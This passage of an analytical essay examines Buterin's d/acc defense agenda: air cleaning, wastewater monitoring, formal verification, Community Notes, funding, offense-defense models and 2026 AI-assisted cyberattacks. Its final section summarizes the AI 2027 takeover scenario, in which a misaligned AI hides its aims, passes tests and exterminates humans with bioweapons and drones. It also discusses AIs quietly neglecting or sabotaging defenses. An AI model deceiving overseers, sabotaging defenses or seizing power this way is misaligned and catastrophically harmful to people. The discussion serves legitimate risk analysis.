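The evidence on mountains is worse for Buterin. *Modalities of Geography* (2022), a chapter of the same book, reports that mountains and islands have only "tenuous relationships with democracy" in worldwide tests. Berkessel (2025), in *Rugged terrain and rigid hierarchy*, used surveys from 78 countries and found more support for military rule and strong leaders where the land was more rugged. Jimenez Ayora and Ulubasoglu (2015) found that rugged countries tend to have weak states and poor rule of law. Switzerland does fit his argument. *An Economic Theory of Switzerland* traces its federalism and direct democracy to its fractured geography. Srebrnik (2004), in *Small Island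 Nations and Democratic Values*, cites several studies that found small islands more democratic than other countries whatever their level of development, but this may be because they are small.

Medieval castles are a counterexample to the simple version of the claim, because they were very easy to defend and helped lords dominate the surrounding villages. Buterin accepts this and says he wants defense like Switzerland's, not feudalism's. So d/acc requires defenses that ordinary people can use without giving more power to whoever provides them.

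Buterin sorts defenses into four domains. Two are physical, one against large threats such as armies and the other against small ones such as germs. The other two concern information. Cyber defense covers attacks where any reasonable person would agree on who the attacker is, while "info defense" covers scams and falsehoods, where people often disagree.

### Biology

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin imagined an airborne disease that kills 45% of the people it infects. Without protection, each patient would infect 18 others, about as many as with measles. Filters or ultraviolet lamps might remove a typical infectious particle from a room in a minute instead of an hour. He guessed that this would cut the number of people each patient infects to nine or fewer.

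An outbreak shrinks only when each patient infects fewer than one other person on average. In a scenario Buterin sets in 2042, most buildings filter their air, and 60% of people wear a mask when a pocket tester detects the virus and stay home if they test positive. Suppose that clean air halves transmission and these precautions cut what remains by 60%:

| Infections per patient, no protection | With clean air | With clean air and precautions |
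|---|---|---|
| 3 (roughly the first strain of Covid) | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 18 (Buterin's worst case) | 9 | 3.6 |

On these assumptions, the measures would easily stop another Covid but would only slow the worst case. Clean air would have to cut transmission by 86%, instead of the assumed 50%, to stop the worst case.

Air cleaning suits d/acc well because a building's owner can install it without asking anyone, and it works on germs nobody has identified yet. In 2022, Ewan Eadie and colleagues tested far-ultraviolet lamps, whose light kills germs but barely penetrates human skin. Five lamps reduced the airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by 98%. Results have been much weaker in buildings where people live. A randomized trial published in 2025 put ordinary germicidal ultraviolet lamps in the shared areas of South Australian care homes. The trial found no significant effect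 in its main comparison, although a secondary analysis found about 12% fewer respiratory infections. Residents could still infect each other in rooms without lamps.

Wastewater testing can give early warning because infected people shed viruses into the sewers, often before they see a doctor. In 2022, British laboratories found poliovirus in London's sewage before any known case of paralysis, and health officials offered extra vaccine to children aged one to nine. Buterin wants many groups, including hobbyists, to collect and publish such data so that no government could hide an outbreak. He thinks such monitoring, together with good analysis of social media, might have revealed Covid a month earlier.

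He also wants vaccines that any modern medical facility could make from published instructions, and nasal sprays that people could use without a specialist. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorize it until December. Local production would help with manufacturing, but someone would still have to run the trials and persuade people that a locally made vaccine was safe.

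### Power, food and communications

Buterin thinks most deaths in a major nuclear war would come from broken supply chains, not from the blasts and radiation. He therefore wants homes and villages to have their own solar power and food, and communications that survive the loss of local cables. Ordinary disasters can also cut off power for months. Nishant Kishore and colleagues surveyed Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria in 2017 and found that the average household had gone 84 days without electricity.

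Solar power has spread with very little central planning. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of panels in 2024, largely because households and businesses wanted to escape an expensive and unreliable grid. Nobody can switch off all those panels at once. But most of them came from China, so their owners depend on one country for replacements.

Buterin's example in communications is Starlink, which provides internet access by satellite. It is much harder to destroy than a few cables, but one company controls it, so users have little protection if its owner decides to cut them off. Reuters reported in 2025 that Elon Musk had ordered coverage cut over parts of Ukraine during a counteroffensive in 2022. Distributed defense is less developed for food, where Buterin mostly just asks whether people could produce more of it locally.

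### Code and hardware

A programmer can sometimes prove that a program has no bugs of a certain kind. She writes a precise statement of what the program must always do, then a mathematical proof that the code does it, and a small checking program verifies every step of the proof. Anyone can rerun the checker, so users don't have to trust the programmer or an official who certifies software.

There is good evidence that this works. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues reported that they had fed random programs to compilers, which translate programmers' code into processor instructions, and found more than 325 bugs. One compiler, CompCert, had a proof of correctness covering most of its work. In six years of processor time, they found no errors in the part the proof covered, though they did find some elsewhere in CompCert. A proof also gives no protection if the programmer stated the wrong requirement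 or the processor is faulty.

Such proofs have traditionally taken experts years to write, and Buterin hopes AI will make them routine. He also expects AI to become very good at finding bugs. If everyone had a perfect bug finder, developers would run it before publishing anything, and attackers would have nothing left to find. This argument seems right for new software, but much less so for old hospital equipment whose manufacturer has closed.

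Secure hardware can protect people even when they make mistakes. A security key, a small device that confirms a login, gives a fake website nothing that works on the real one. Google said in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring the keys in early 2017. The user holds the key but has to trust whoever made the chip inside, so decentralists want chips that outsiders can inspect.

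### Truth without a ministry

Community Notes lets users of the social network X add context or corrections to posts. Other users rate each note, but a simple majority does not decide whether it appears. The software fits every rating to a formula, in Buterin's terms roughly:

rating = baseline + user's friendliness + note's helpfulness + (user's polarity × note's polarity)

A friendly user rates most notes highly. Polarity represents which side a user is on. If users with a polarity of +1 like a note and those with −1 dislike it, the polarity term explains the ratings and the note's helpfulness score stays low. If both groups like the note, polarity can't explain the ratings, so the software gives the note a high helpfulness score and X shows it to everyone. One successful note corrected a post by Stephen King that presented a monthly number of Covid deaths as a daily one.

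In a 2025 study, Isaac Slaughter and colleagues estimated that a Community Note on X reduced reposts by 46% after it appeared, but by only 12% over the post's lifetime, because most of the sharing happened before the note appeared. Buterin heard complaints that notes on posts about the war in Gaza also came too late, and that organized accounts were voting down notes about Ukraine. X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can check the results, but it can also change or close the system at any time.

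Prediction markets may react faster. Traders buy a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents suggests a 60% chance, and anyone who knows better can profit by correcting it. Joyce Berg and colleagues found that a small market at the University of Iowa came closer than polls to the results of American presidential elections 74% of the time. But someone has to rule on what happened. In March 2025, a trader with about a quarter of the votes in a blockchain system helped settle a market on Polymarket as though Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, which it had not. Buterin suggests borrowing from prediction markets in Community Notes by giving more weight to people whose early votes match the later consensus.

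### Resilience or nonproliferation?

Some people who do not call themselves d/acc reach similar conclusions. The usual alternative to distributed defense is nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI away from dangerous people. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) models it on the control of nuclear material. Governments would make sure AI chips go only to legitimate users, protect model weights and research secrets from theft, and require safeguards in the models.

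The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit the harm from attacks and accidents and to recover from them. They give several reasons:

- The knowledge needed to build strong models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become ever more draconian.
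- Restrictions leave fewer models in use, and a flaw in one that everybody relies on exposes everybody. Worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s for this reason.
- If the weights leak or safety training fails, a society that relied on restrictions has little else to fall back on.
- Bioterrorists need materials and equipment whether they get their instructions from AI or the internet, so controls on those work in both cases.

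Narayanan and Kapoor think almost everyone should support most resilience measures, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They think a few others, including open models and competition among regulators, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They favor pursuing these too, but cautiously and while staying ready to change course.

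Their view depends on AI transforming the economy over decades, as electricity did. They expect this pace because organizations adopt new tools slowly even when the tools improve fast. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that a gradual start does not show that AI will keep behaving like past technologies, but it accepts that their policies may be right anyway.

Slow adoption is also a weaker argument for resilience than it first appears. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that attackers can skip the slow organizational adoption that defenders usually go through. If a hospital takes five years to buy better security and a criminal takes an afternoon to download a model, slow adoption favors the criminal. Kapoor and Narayanan's stronger argument for resilience is that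 open models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions delay attackers by only a few months, and defenders should use that time.

### Who pays?

Many of these defenses are public goods, which benefit people who do not pay for them. Suppose an office's air filters cost the company $10,000 a year and save it $6,000 in sick days. They also save people outside the company $20,000 by keeping its workers from infecting them. Society gains $16,000, but the company loses $4,000, so it probably won't buy the filters.

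In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) considers this one of d/acc's main gaps. Covid vaccine makers captured almost none of the value they created, and he thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. Buterin's preference for openness makes the problem worse, because a company that publishes its designs cannot easily charge a high price for them.

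Buterin proposes funding public goods without letting a central planner choose them. In quadratic funding, which he helped develop, donors give to projects and a matching fund tops up the donations. The formula adds the square roots of the donations and squares the result. If 100 people give $1 each, the project should receive 100<sup>2</sup>, or $10,000, while a single gift of $100 earns no match. In practice, the fund scales the amounts down to what it can afford. Many small donations therefore attract far more matching money than one large one, but someone could cheat by posing as many people. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, could help by letting people show that they are real and distinct without revealing who they are.

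Buterin admits that quadratic funding tends to become a popularity contest and to neglect little-known software that other programs depend on. Having a small panel pay for past successes avoids some of these problems but favors the panel's friends. In his newest idea, "deep funding", jurors answer narrow questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. Competing AI models extend those answers to thousands of other projects, and the models that best match the jurors' answers get the most weight. This might distribute money well, but the money would still have to be raised some other way.

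Much of d/acc's money came by accident. In 2021 someone gave Buterin a large supply of a joke cryptocurrency named after a dog breed, and he gave much of it to a Covid relief group in India. He expected it to raise at most $25 million, but it raised about $470 million. The group spent more than half, mostly in India, and some of the rest went to Balvi, a fund for open research on early detection, masks, tests, air cleaning and long Covid. In January 2026 Buterin also set aside 16,384 ether, then worth around $45 million, largely for open and secure hardware and software.

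These gifts are large but small next to the need. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that many neglected biological defenses would take "zero authoritarianism" and at most $5 billion of government money. If a pandemic costs $10 trillion, that spending would pay for itself by making one just 0.05 percentage points less likely. But in August 2025 the American health department ended 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The administration also proposed cutting the national wastewater program from about $125 million a year to $25 million.

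### Defenses that need a center

Disease detection is hard to run without some central organization. Somebody has to persuade hundreds of sewage plants to send samples, make the results comparable and decide when a strange genetic sequence justifies an alarm. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies, and that the American government is bad at these. They think this is partly why officials are tempted to restrict a few AI companies by executive order instead.

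Decentralists can reasonably distinguish an agency that publishes warnings from one that grants permission. Someone who captured the wastewater program could hide an outbreak or raise a false alarm, but could not stop anyone from building AI, and independent laboratories could expose them. Buterin also blames central bodies for some failures during Covid, including the World Health Organization's long delay in acknowledging that the virus was airborne.

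Other defenses do require permission. Kapoor and Narayanan want companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders, and they want tighter tracking of dangerous materials. Screening works only if nearly every supplier does it, since a terrorist needs just one that doesn't, so the law would probably have to require it. That is a kind of centralized control, but it applies to a few companies selling DNA and leaves everyone else free to use AI.

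## Can attackers outpace distributed defense?

Clean air, faster vaccines and software without bugs would reduce the harm from many attacks. Pessimists doubt this would be enough, because the AI that helps a hospital secure its computers can also help a criminal break into them. They worry both about people who use AI as a weapon and about AI that attacks on its own. The danger from people is easier to judge, since criminals and governments already use AI in attacks.

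### What decides the balance?

Attackers may outpace distributed defense partly because attacking can cost much less than defending. A criminal pays almost nothing to send another million scam emails, while a hospital may have to spend millions to replace its old computers. Defenders may also get little warning. A country can usually see an army gathering at its border, but a company often learns about a secret flaw in its software only after someone has used it.

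Some harms take much longer to repair than others, and some can't be repaired at all. A bank can cancel a stolen card in minutes, but even the first Covid vaccines took most of a year to reach the public. Once a thief has copied a medical record, the patient can't make it private again.

Finally, the damage from one successful attack varies widely. A stolen card costs the bank some money, while one release of a contagious virus could kill millions.

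These factors can point in different directions for the same attack, which makes it hard to say which side the balance favors. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) explains that people use "balance" to mean the extent of the damage, the difficulty of attacking and several other things. It concludes that deciding which side is ahead is probably not very useful, because the goal is to help defense either way. This is good advice for someone choosing which defenses to fund. But decentralists claim that distributed defense can keep the damage survivable without restrictions on who has AI, and that claim depends on which side is ahead, at least for the worst attacks.

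### When both sides get better tools

AI will probably make both attackers and defenders more capable. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask which side gains when both invest more. Earlier writers often treated the balance as a fixed ratio, so that if $3 million of attack just overcomes $1 million of defense, then $6 million just overcomes $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the ratio can change as the amounts grow. A wall along half a border is nearly useless because an invader will go around it, so a country that doubles its wall to cover the whole border gets much more than twice the protection. France's Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940.

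They find the same effect in a simple model of hacking. A program has N flaws, and the attacker and defender each discover some of them at random. A flaw that the attacker knows about and the defender doesn't is a "zero day", which the attacker can use. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, with neither number above N, the expected number of zero days is:

A × (1 − D/N)

The fraction D/N is the share of the attacker's discoveries that the defender has also made. If there are 100 flaws and each unit of effort finds one until none are left, the attacker can expect this many zero days:

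| Attacker's effort | Defender makes the same effort | Defender makes half the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |
| 150 | 0 | 25 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 |

At first, more effort on both sides helps the attacker, because there are so many flaws that the two rarely find the same ones. As effort keeps growing, the defender finds most of the flaws and the attacker has few left to use. If the defender makes only half the effort, the attacker's best result is twice as good and the turning point comes at twice the effort. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that this result matters in practice only if companies invest in defense.

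The model leaves out some things that help attackers. Programmers keep adding flaws, so if defenders remove half the flaws each year and programmers then add 20, the number settles at 40 and never reaches zero. The model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, although a hospital that hasn't installed the fix is still vulnerable.

Another simplifying assumption, that the two sides find flaws at random, makes the model underestimate defense. If both sides use the same AI to search the same program, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap favors the defender. This is a fairly good argument for giving defenders access to at least the models attackers have.

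Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together produce early gains for offense and later gains for defense. A fully defended point must be safe, and a defender with enough resources must be able to defend every point fully. Lower levels of investment must leave gaps, and an attack that fails at every point must fail as a whole.

Missile defense probably doesn't meet the requirement that the defender can cover every point. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor works 90% of the time. On average, one missile gets through if the enemy fires 10, and 100 get through if it fires 1,000. More interceptors would help, but a ship can only use so many at once, partly because they would get in each other's way. More investment on both sides therefore keeps helping the attacker.

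Software looks more like the wall than like missile defense, because a program has a limited number of flaws and programmers can in principle remove nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogen attacks to future work, so their paper doesn't settle the case that worries pessimists most.

### One success in a thousand tries

Suppose a defense has a 99.9% chance of stopping each attack, independent of the others. The chance that it stops all of 1,000 attacks is 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%.

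A bank can tolerate a defense that fails about once in a thousand attempts. If thieves attempt a million frauds of $500 each in a year, the bank loses about $500,000 instead of $500 million, and it can recover that loss through slightly higher fees. It can also study the thefts that succeeded and block similar ones.

For attacks that could start a pandemic, whether any succeeds matters much more than how many succeed on average. To keep the chance of even one success in 1,000 attempts to 1%, a defense would need a 99.999% chance of stopping each attempt. No fee could make up for millions of deaths, and defenders might learn how to stop the attack only after most people had caught the disease.

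No one has seen anywhere near a thousand competent attempts to start a pandemic. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to kill people with anthrax and botulinum toxin failed. Pessimists expect AI to increase both the number of people who try and their chance of success. Ten attempts that each have a 0.1% chance give a total risk of about 1%. If AI makes attempts ten times as common and each one ten times as likely to succeed, the total risk rises to about 63%.

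This arithmetic somewhat understates the value of distributed defense, much of which is meant to limit outbreaks after they start. Suppose 0.1% of attempts cause an outbreak, and clean air, testing and vaccines contain nine outbreaks in ten. Then the chance of at least one uncontained outbreak in 1,000 attempts is just under 10%, instead of 63%. That is a big improvement, but still very dangerous if there really are that many attempts.

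### Cyberattacks in the fall of 2026

Defenders seemed to be doing well in early fall. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates for months without a comparable rise in attacks. On November 3, Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in the previous month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts still hadn't seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws, though Horne thought a surge of incidents might be close.

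Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, explains that attackers were using software designed to help companies test their own security, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. These tools search a target thoroughly, learn from failed attempts and cost little to run. One of them, Artex, was reportedly behind an October attack that compromised the European Commission.

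Other countries reported similar trouble. According to Nippon.com, Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, and experts think many of them involved AI. That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven in the spring. The figure may exaggerate the number of separate attacks, since one break-in at a shared supplier could lead to many reports. On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek.

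Attacks can rise despite the record patching because the attackers didn't need new flaws. The NCSC said they were exploiting familiar weaknesses, such as a forgotten key that once might have gone unnoticed for years. A software maker can't fix that with an update. The agency also said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen, and that the current tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect.

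This supports an important part of the decentralist case, since ordinary defenses could have stopped most of the attacks without any restrictions on AI. But the same advice existed before the attacks, and many organizations hadn't followed it. NCSC's *Cyber chief* attributes Britain's exposure partly to years of "tech on the cheap" and predicts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Distributed defense may still fail often enough to matter, because it depends on organizations using it.

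Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, has a more general explanation for why defenders fall behind. An attacker's AI has a clear signal of success, because it either gets into a computer or doesn't. A defender's AI lacks that signal, and it works on systems that people are using, so blocking the wrong connection could shut down the company it was supposed to protect. Chismon therefore thinks a person has to approve many defensive actions, which is slow, and he expects AI to help attackers more in the short term.

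Defenders can avoid part of this problem. Anthropic announced in October that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. By comparison, experts once spent about 20 person-years proving that seL4, a small operating system kernel, was correct. A proof has a clear signal of success, since the checker either accepts or rejects it. Programmers can also test a repaired library before anyone relies on it, so a mistake needn't shut down a hospital.

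The 123 proofs cover less than a reader might expect. One shows, for example, that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. That proof wouldn't help a company whose employee left a password in a public file. Still, the project is strong evidence that AI can make thorough defense of software much cheaper, which would bring software closer to the bottom rows of the table, where attackers run out of flaws.

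The reassuring part of the NCSC's report may also become outdated. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built, although the testers had planted no flaw in it. In response, the NCSC advised organizations to connect fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours. If criminals get models like these, they will no longer depend on forgotten keys, and many organizations still take weeks to install fixes.

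### Encryption

Encryption normally favors defense, but on December 2 American security agencies warned that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of it. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the discoveries affect some systems in current use but pose no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, eight large companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, urged organizations to adopt newer encryption as soon as possible in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). The newer methods are designed to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break much of the encryption now in use.

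Despite the rumors, experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. In the best-known discovery, unreleased Claude models found a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the new encryption standards. According to Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, independent cryptographers noted that the method would take far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. But the National Security Agency (NSA) didn't identify the companies or the algorithms in its warning, so there may be other discoveries that are not public.

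The best-known attack therefore targets the same new standards that are recommended as a defense. The NSA still recommends them, and Anthropic says its result only lowers long-term confidence in the type of mathematics the standards use. But the episode shows why the NSA also wants "cryptographic agility", the ability to replace one method quickly with another. A shortcut in widely used mathematics could expose nearly everyone at once, not just the users of one flawed program.

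Encryption is especially slow to replace because some of it is built into equipment that lasts for decades. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, and better encryption can't protect copies that have already been taken. Suppose a hospital needs its records to stay private for 30 years and takes five years to change its encryption. Anyone who has copied the records and learns to break the old encryption within 35 years can read at least some that should still be private.

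This is a problem for distributed defense because millions of organizations have to act before there is an obvious emergency. It is also some evidence for distributed defense, because the companies warned the government and outside experts, which gave defenders time to prepare. But a June executive order gives American agencies until 2035 to finish changing their encryption, so they could easily waste that time.

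### Biology

The best direct test of whether AI helps beginners do dangerous biology was fairly reassuring. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without help from AI models. Both groups could use the internet. The tasks together resembled building a virus from its genetic code. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, which was not a significant difference.

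So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers later estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean AI was a hindrance. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't make beginners as capable as virologists. It provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills that beginners lack, and even less about late-2026 models, which are much more capable.

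Pessimists worry more about biology than about hacking because people can't replace a vulnerable immune system the way they can replace vulnerable software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that finds attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. Having better AI may not help defenders much. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that even a very capable model of proteins might not find a cure for a poison designed with a weaker model. Curing someone is harder than poisoning them because a cure has to work inside a living person without doing too much harm.

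Whether Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern applies to pathogens depends on what defenders are trying to cover. If they need a separate vaccine for every possible virus, they can never cover them all, and biology looks like missile defense. But diseases spread by relatively few routes, such as air, water and touch, and defenders might be able to cover those. Clean air, for example, works against an airborne virus that nobody has seen before. This is probably the strongest reason to take d/acc seriously in biology, though it depends on air cleaning working much better in practice than it has in some trials.

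Even defenses that only slow an outbreak can be very valuable. Suppose a new disease starts with one patient, the number of cases doubles every three days, and a vaccine takes 100 days. That is enough time for 33 doublings, or more cases than there are people on Earth. Growth would slow well before that, but the vaccine would come too late for most people. If air filters, masks and testing lengthened the doubling time to ten days, there would be only about 1,000 cases when the vaccine arrived. A vaccine that quick would be unusual, though, and the filters would have to be in place before the outbreak.

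### Giving defenders a head start

Some people on both sides favor letting defenders use a powerful new model before attackers can. A developer could first offer it only to software makers, hospitals and security researchers, or wait several months before publishing the weights. Anthropic did something similar with its encryption discovery, which it showed to outside cryptographers and the American government before publishing.

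Early warning helps most when the people who receive it can fix the problem. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes the legal scholar Peter Swire's contrast between software and minefields. Software flaws are hard to keep secret, and programmers who learn of one can repair it, so disclosure tends to help defenders. An army gains little by publishing a map of its mines, because outsiders can tell it little about them. By the same reasoning, early warning should be very useful for software flaws but much less useful for an engineered virus that has no treatment.

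The length of the head start needed depends mainly on how quickly people install fixes. Suppose software makers take 30 days to find and fix the flaws a new model reveals, and half of the remaining exposed users install the fixes every 30 days after that. If attackers get the model after 30 days, no users are protected yet. After 90 days, 75% are protected, and after 180 days, 97% are. Old equipment that nobody updates would remain vulnerable no matter how long the head start was.

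Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months, so defenders who can use the closed models right away get some head start without any new rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, suggests that unexpected AI discoveries like those in cryptography would be more frightening if closed American models didn't have a large lead. If open models caught up, governments might require a fixed waiting period before anyone published the weights of a dangerous one. But the rule would have to bind developers in China too, and the attackers the NCSC described could avoid the wait because they were buying illegal access to commercial models.

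### Who picks the defenders?

Someone has to decide who counts as a defender, which brings back some of the central control that decentralists oppose. Almost any list would include the eight companies that signed the encryption statement, but it might leave out an unpaid volunteer who maintains a small but essential library, although OpenSSL and xz show how much can depend on such people. The American government already made this sort of choice in June 2026, when it let some "trusted" American firms use Anthropic's restricted models.

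The power is narrower than a licensing office's, because those left out can still build and use other AI. But if new models keep arriving, a six-month wait for each one would keep the chosen organizations permanently six months ahead of everyone else. They could use that lead against competitors as well as hackers, and if AI progress were fast enough, it might be decisive.

Governments have a further conflict of interest, since the agencies that protect computers often break into them too. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. According to Microsoft, the exploit was stolen from the NSA, which had reportedly used the flaw for years without telling the company. Microsoft had released a fix almost two months before the worm appeared, but many hospitals hadn't installed it. An agency with early access to a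 model that finds flaws would face the same temptation to keep the most useful ones secret.

Rules could limit the favoritism. A developer could offer access to anyone who maintains software with more than a set number of users, publish the list, and let an independent body hear appeals. A fixed waiting period would be harder to abuse than one that officials could extend. Access through the developer's own service would be safer than handing out the weights.

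For open-source software, the developer could avoid much of the selection problem by running the model itself and sending repairs to whoever maintains the code. The 123 verified libraries show that this can work on a fairly large scale. Volunteer maintainers wouldn't need access to the most powerful model, and attackers wouldn't get it. But the developer would still choose which software to repair first, and it would know about flaws in other people's software before they did.

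## Would distributed defense hold against a superhuman AI?

People who let an AI repair their software have to trust it not to introduce new flaws. Pessimists think such trust could be fatal once AI is much more capable than people. The attacker might then be an AI acting for itself rather than a criminal using one, and the defenders might depend on AI systems that share its faults. Nobody has seen such an AI, so much of the argument has been hypothetical.

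### The takeover in *AI 2027*

In April 2025 a team that included Daniel Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander published *AI 2027*, an imagined history of the next few years. In one of its two endings, the leading American company keeps racing although its AI has secretly developed aims of its own. The AI does well on tests and China is close behind, so the government uses it throughout the military. The AI helps the country build robots and factories very quickly. By mid-2030 humans have become an impediment to it, so it releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities. Once these have infected almost everyone, a chemical spray triggers them, most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

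Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, accepted the earlier steps for the sake of argument and disputed this one. He objected that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers while everyone else's defenses hardly improve, even though it also includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, he wrote, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings.

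For biological defense, he multiplied three effects. Cleaner air might cut transmission fourfold, telling people immediately that they are infected might cut it threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system might cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission 18-fold, about enough to stop even a measles outbreak from growing. He also expects devices that continuously sequence viruses in the environment, so a new disease couldn't spread undetected for long. His more speculative ideas include a wearable device that makes and injects a treatment for whatever disease its wearer has just caught.

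Buterin concedes that distributed defense wouldn't stop mosquito-sized killer drones or "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules, and that a biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous. But he doesn't think humans need a complete victory, because an AI that already has a powerful position has a lot to lose, and a good chance that its attack would partly fail might deter it.

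On hacking, he thinks AI will eventually let programmers remove the flaws from software that people's lives depend on. In the scenario, the leading company has 100 million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 2,400 times as fast as a person. He argues that if they can't write a secure program, superintelligence is much less powerful than the scenario assumes. His argument works only if the copies want the program to be secure.

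To counter persuasion, Buterin wants people to have AI on their own devices that is loyal to them and warns them of manipulation. A Taiwanese app already checks messages for rumors and suspicious links. A superintelligent persuader would then face a person with an analyzer only slightly less intelligent than the persuader. Most people might not have one in time, so he would settle at first for protecting politicians, officials and programmers.

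He says these defenses depend on three conditions. Local authorities that the AI doesn't control must run physical security, the AI must not be able to disable everyone's defenses at once by hacking, and it must not control public opinion so completely that nobody tries to resist.

### Whose AI builds the defenses?

In his comments on the essay, which he reposted as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agreed that a friendly rival AI could foil any particular attack, including a biological one. But the AI 2027 scenario has no friendly rival, because nobody learns how to make AI loyal to anyone. The Chinese AI is misaligned too, and he imagines the leading American company absorbing or crushing its competitors. He added that secure computers wouldn't be enough to win a war. France could have a power grid that no superintelligence could hack and still lose to an army of robots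 built by the world's two largest economies.

In the discussion below the essay, Abram Demski objected more generally that Buterin answers the attacks people have thought of, but a superintelligence would probably find a better one. This is hard to argue with, since beginners at chess can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without knowing which moves will beat them. Still, the objection is weaker against general defenses such as air filters than against narrow ones such as vaccines, and it is most serious for attacks through a route nobody has thought to protect.

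Demski also pointed out that in this scenario the defensive technology would come from AI, and the best AIs would all be on the same side. They could fail to invent a defense against themselves, or supply one that didn't work.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the work on AI-enabled coups, thought people might notice if an AI neglected important defensive projects. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising projects and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the AI missed an excellent idea, that would be some evidence against it. Kokotajlo replied that the AI could fund plenty of impressive projects and neglect only those that mattered, and people would disagree about whether it was malicious or just had different priorities. He accepted that things would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI. So Davidson's test might help people who were already suspicious, but it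 would do little for those who already trusted the AI, as most of the leaders in *AI 2027* do.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that protective AI would arrive in time even if progress were gradual. He asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged. One missing product is weak evidence, but it shows that a defense can be technically possible and still not exist when people need it.

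Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that longer timelines would leave more room for defenses, that hostility to open source has become riskier, and that planning for a single dominant AI is worrying. But he doesn't think society can always protect every potential victim. For example, it deals with murder mainly by catching murderers, because it would be impractical for everyone to wear body armor.

### When would AI systems check one another?

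Buterin's defenses would have a much better chance if there were several strong AIs and some of them exposed or resisted the others. According to Bayesian Investor, *Gaming the Future*, a book from the Foresight Institute, is optimistic that a variety of AIs could reproduce the checks and balances of the American constitution. That would probably require four conditions.

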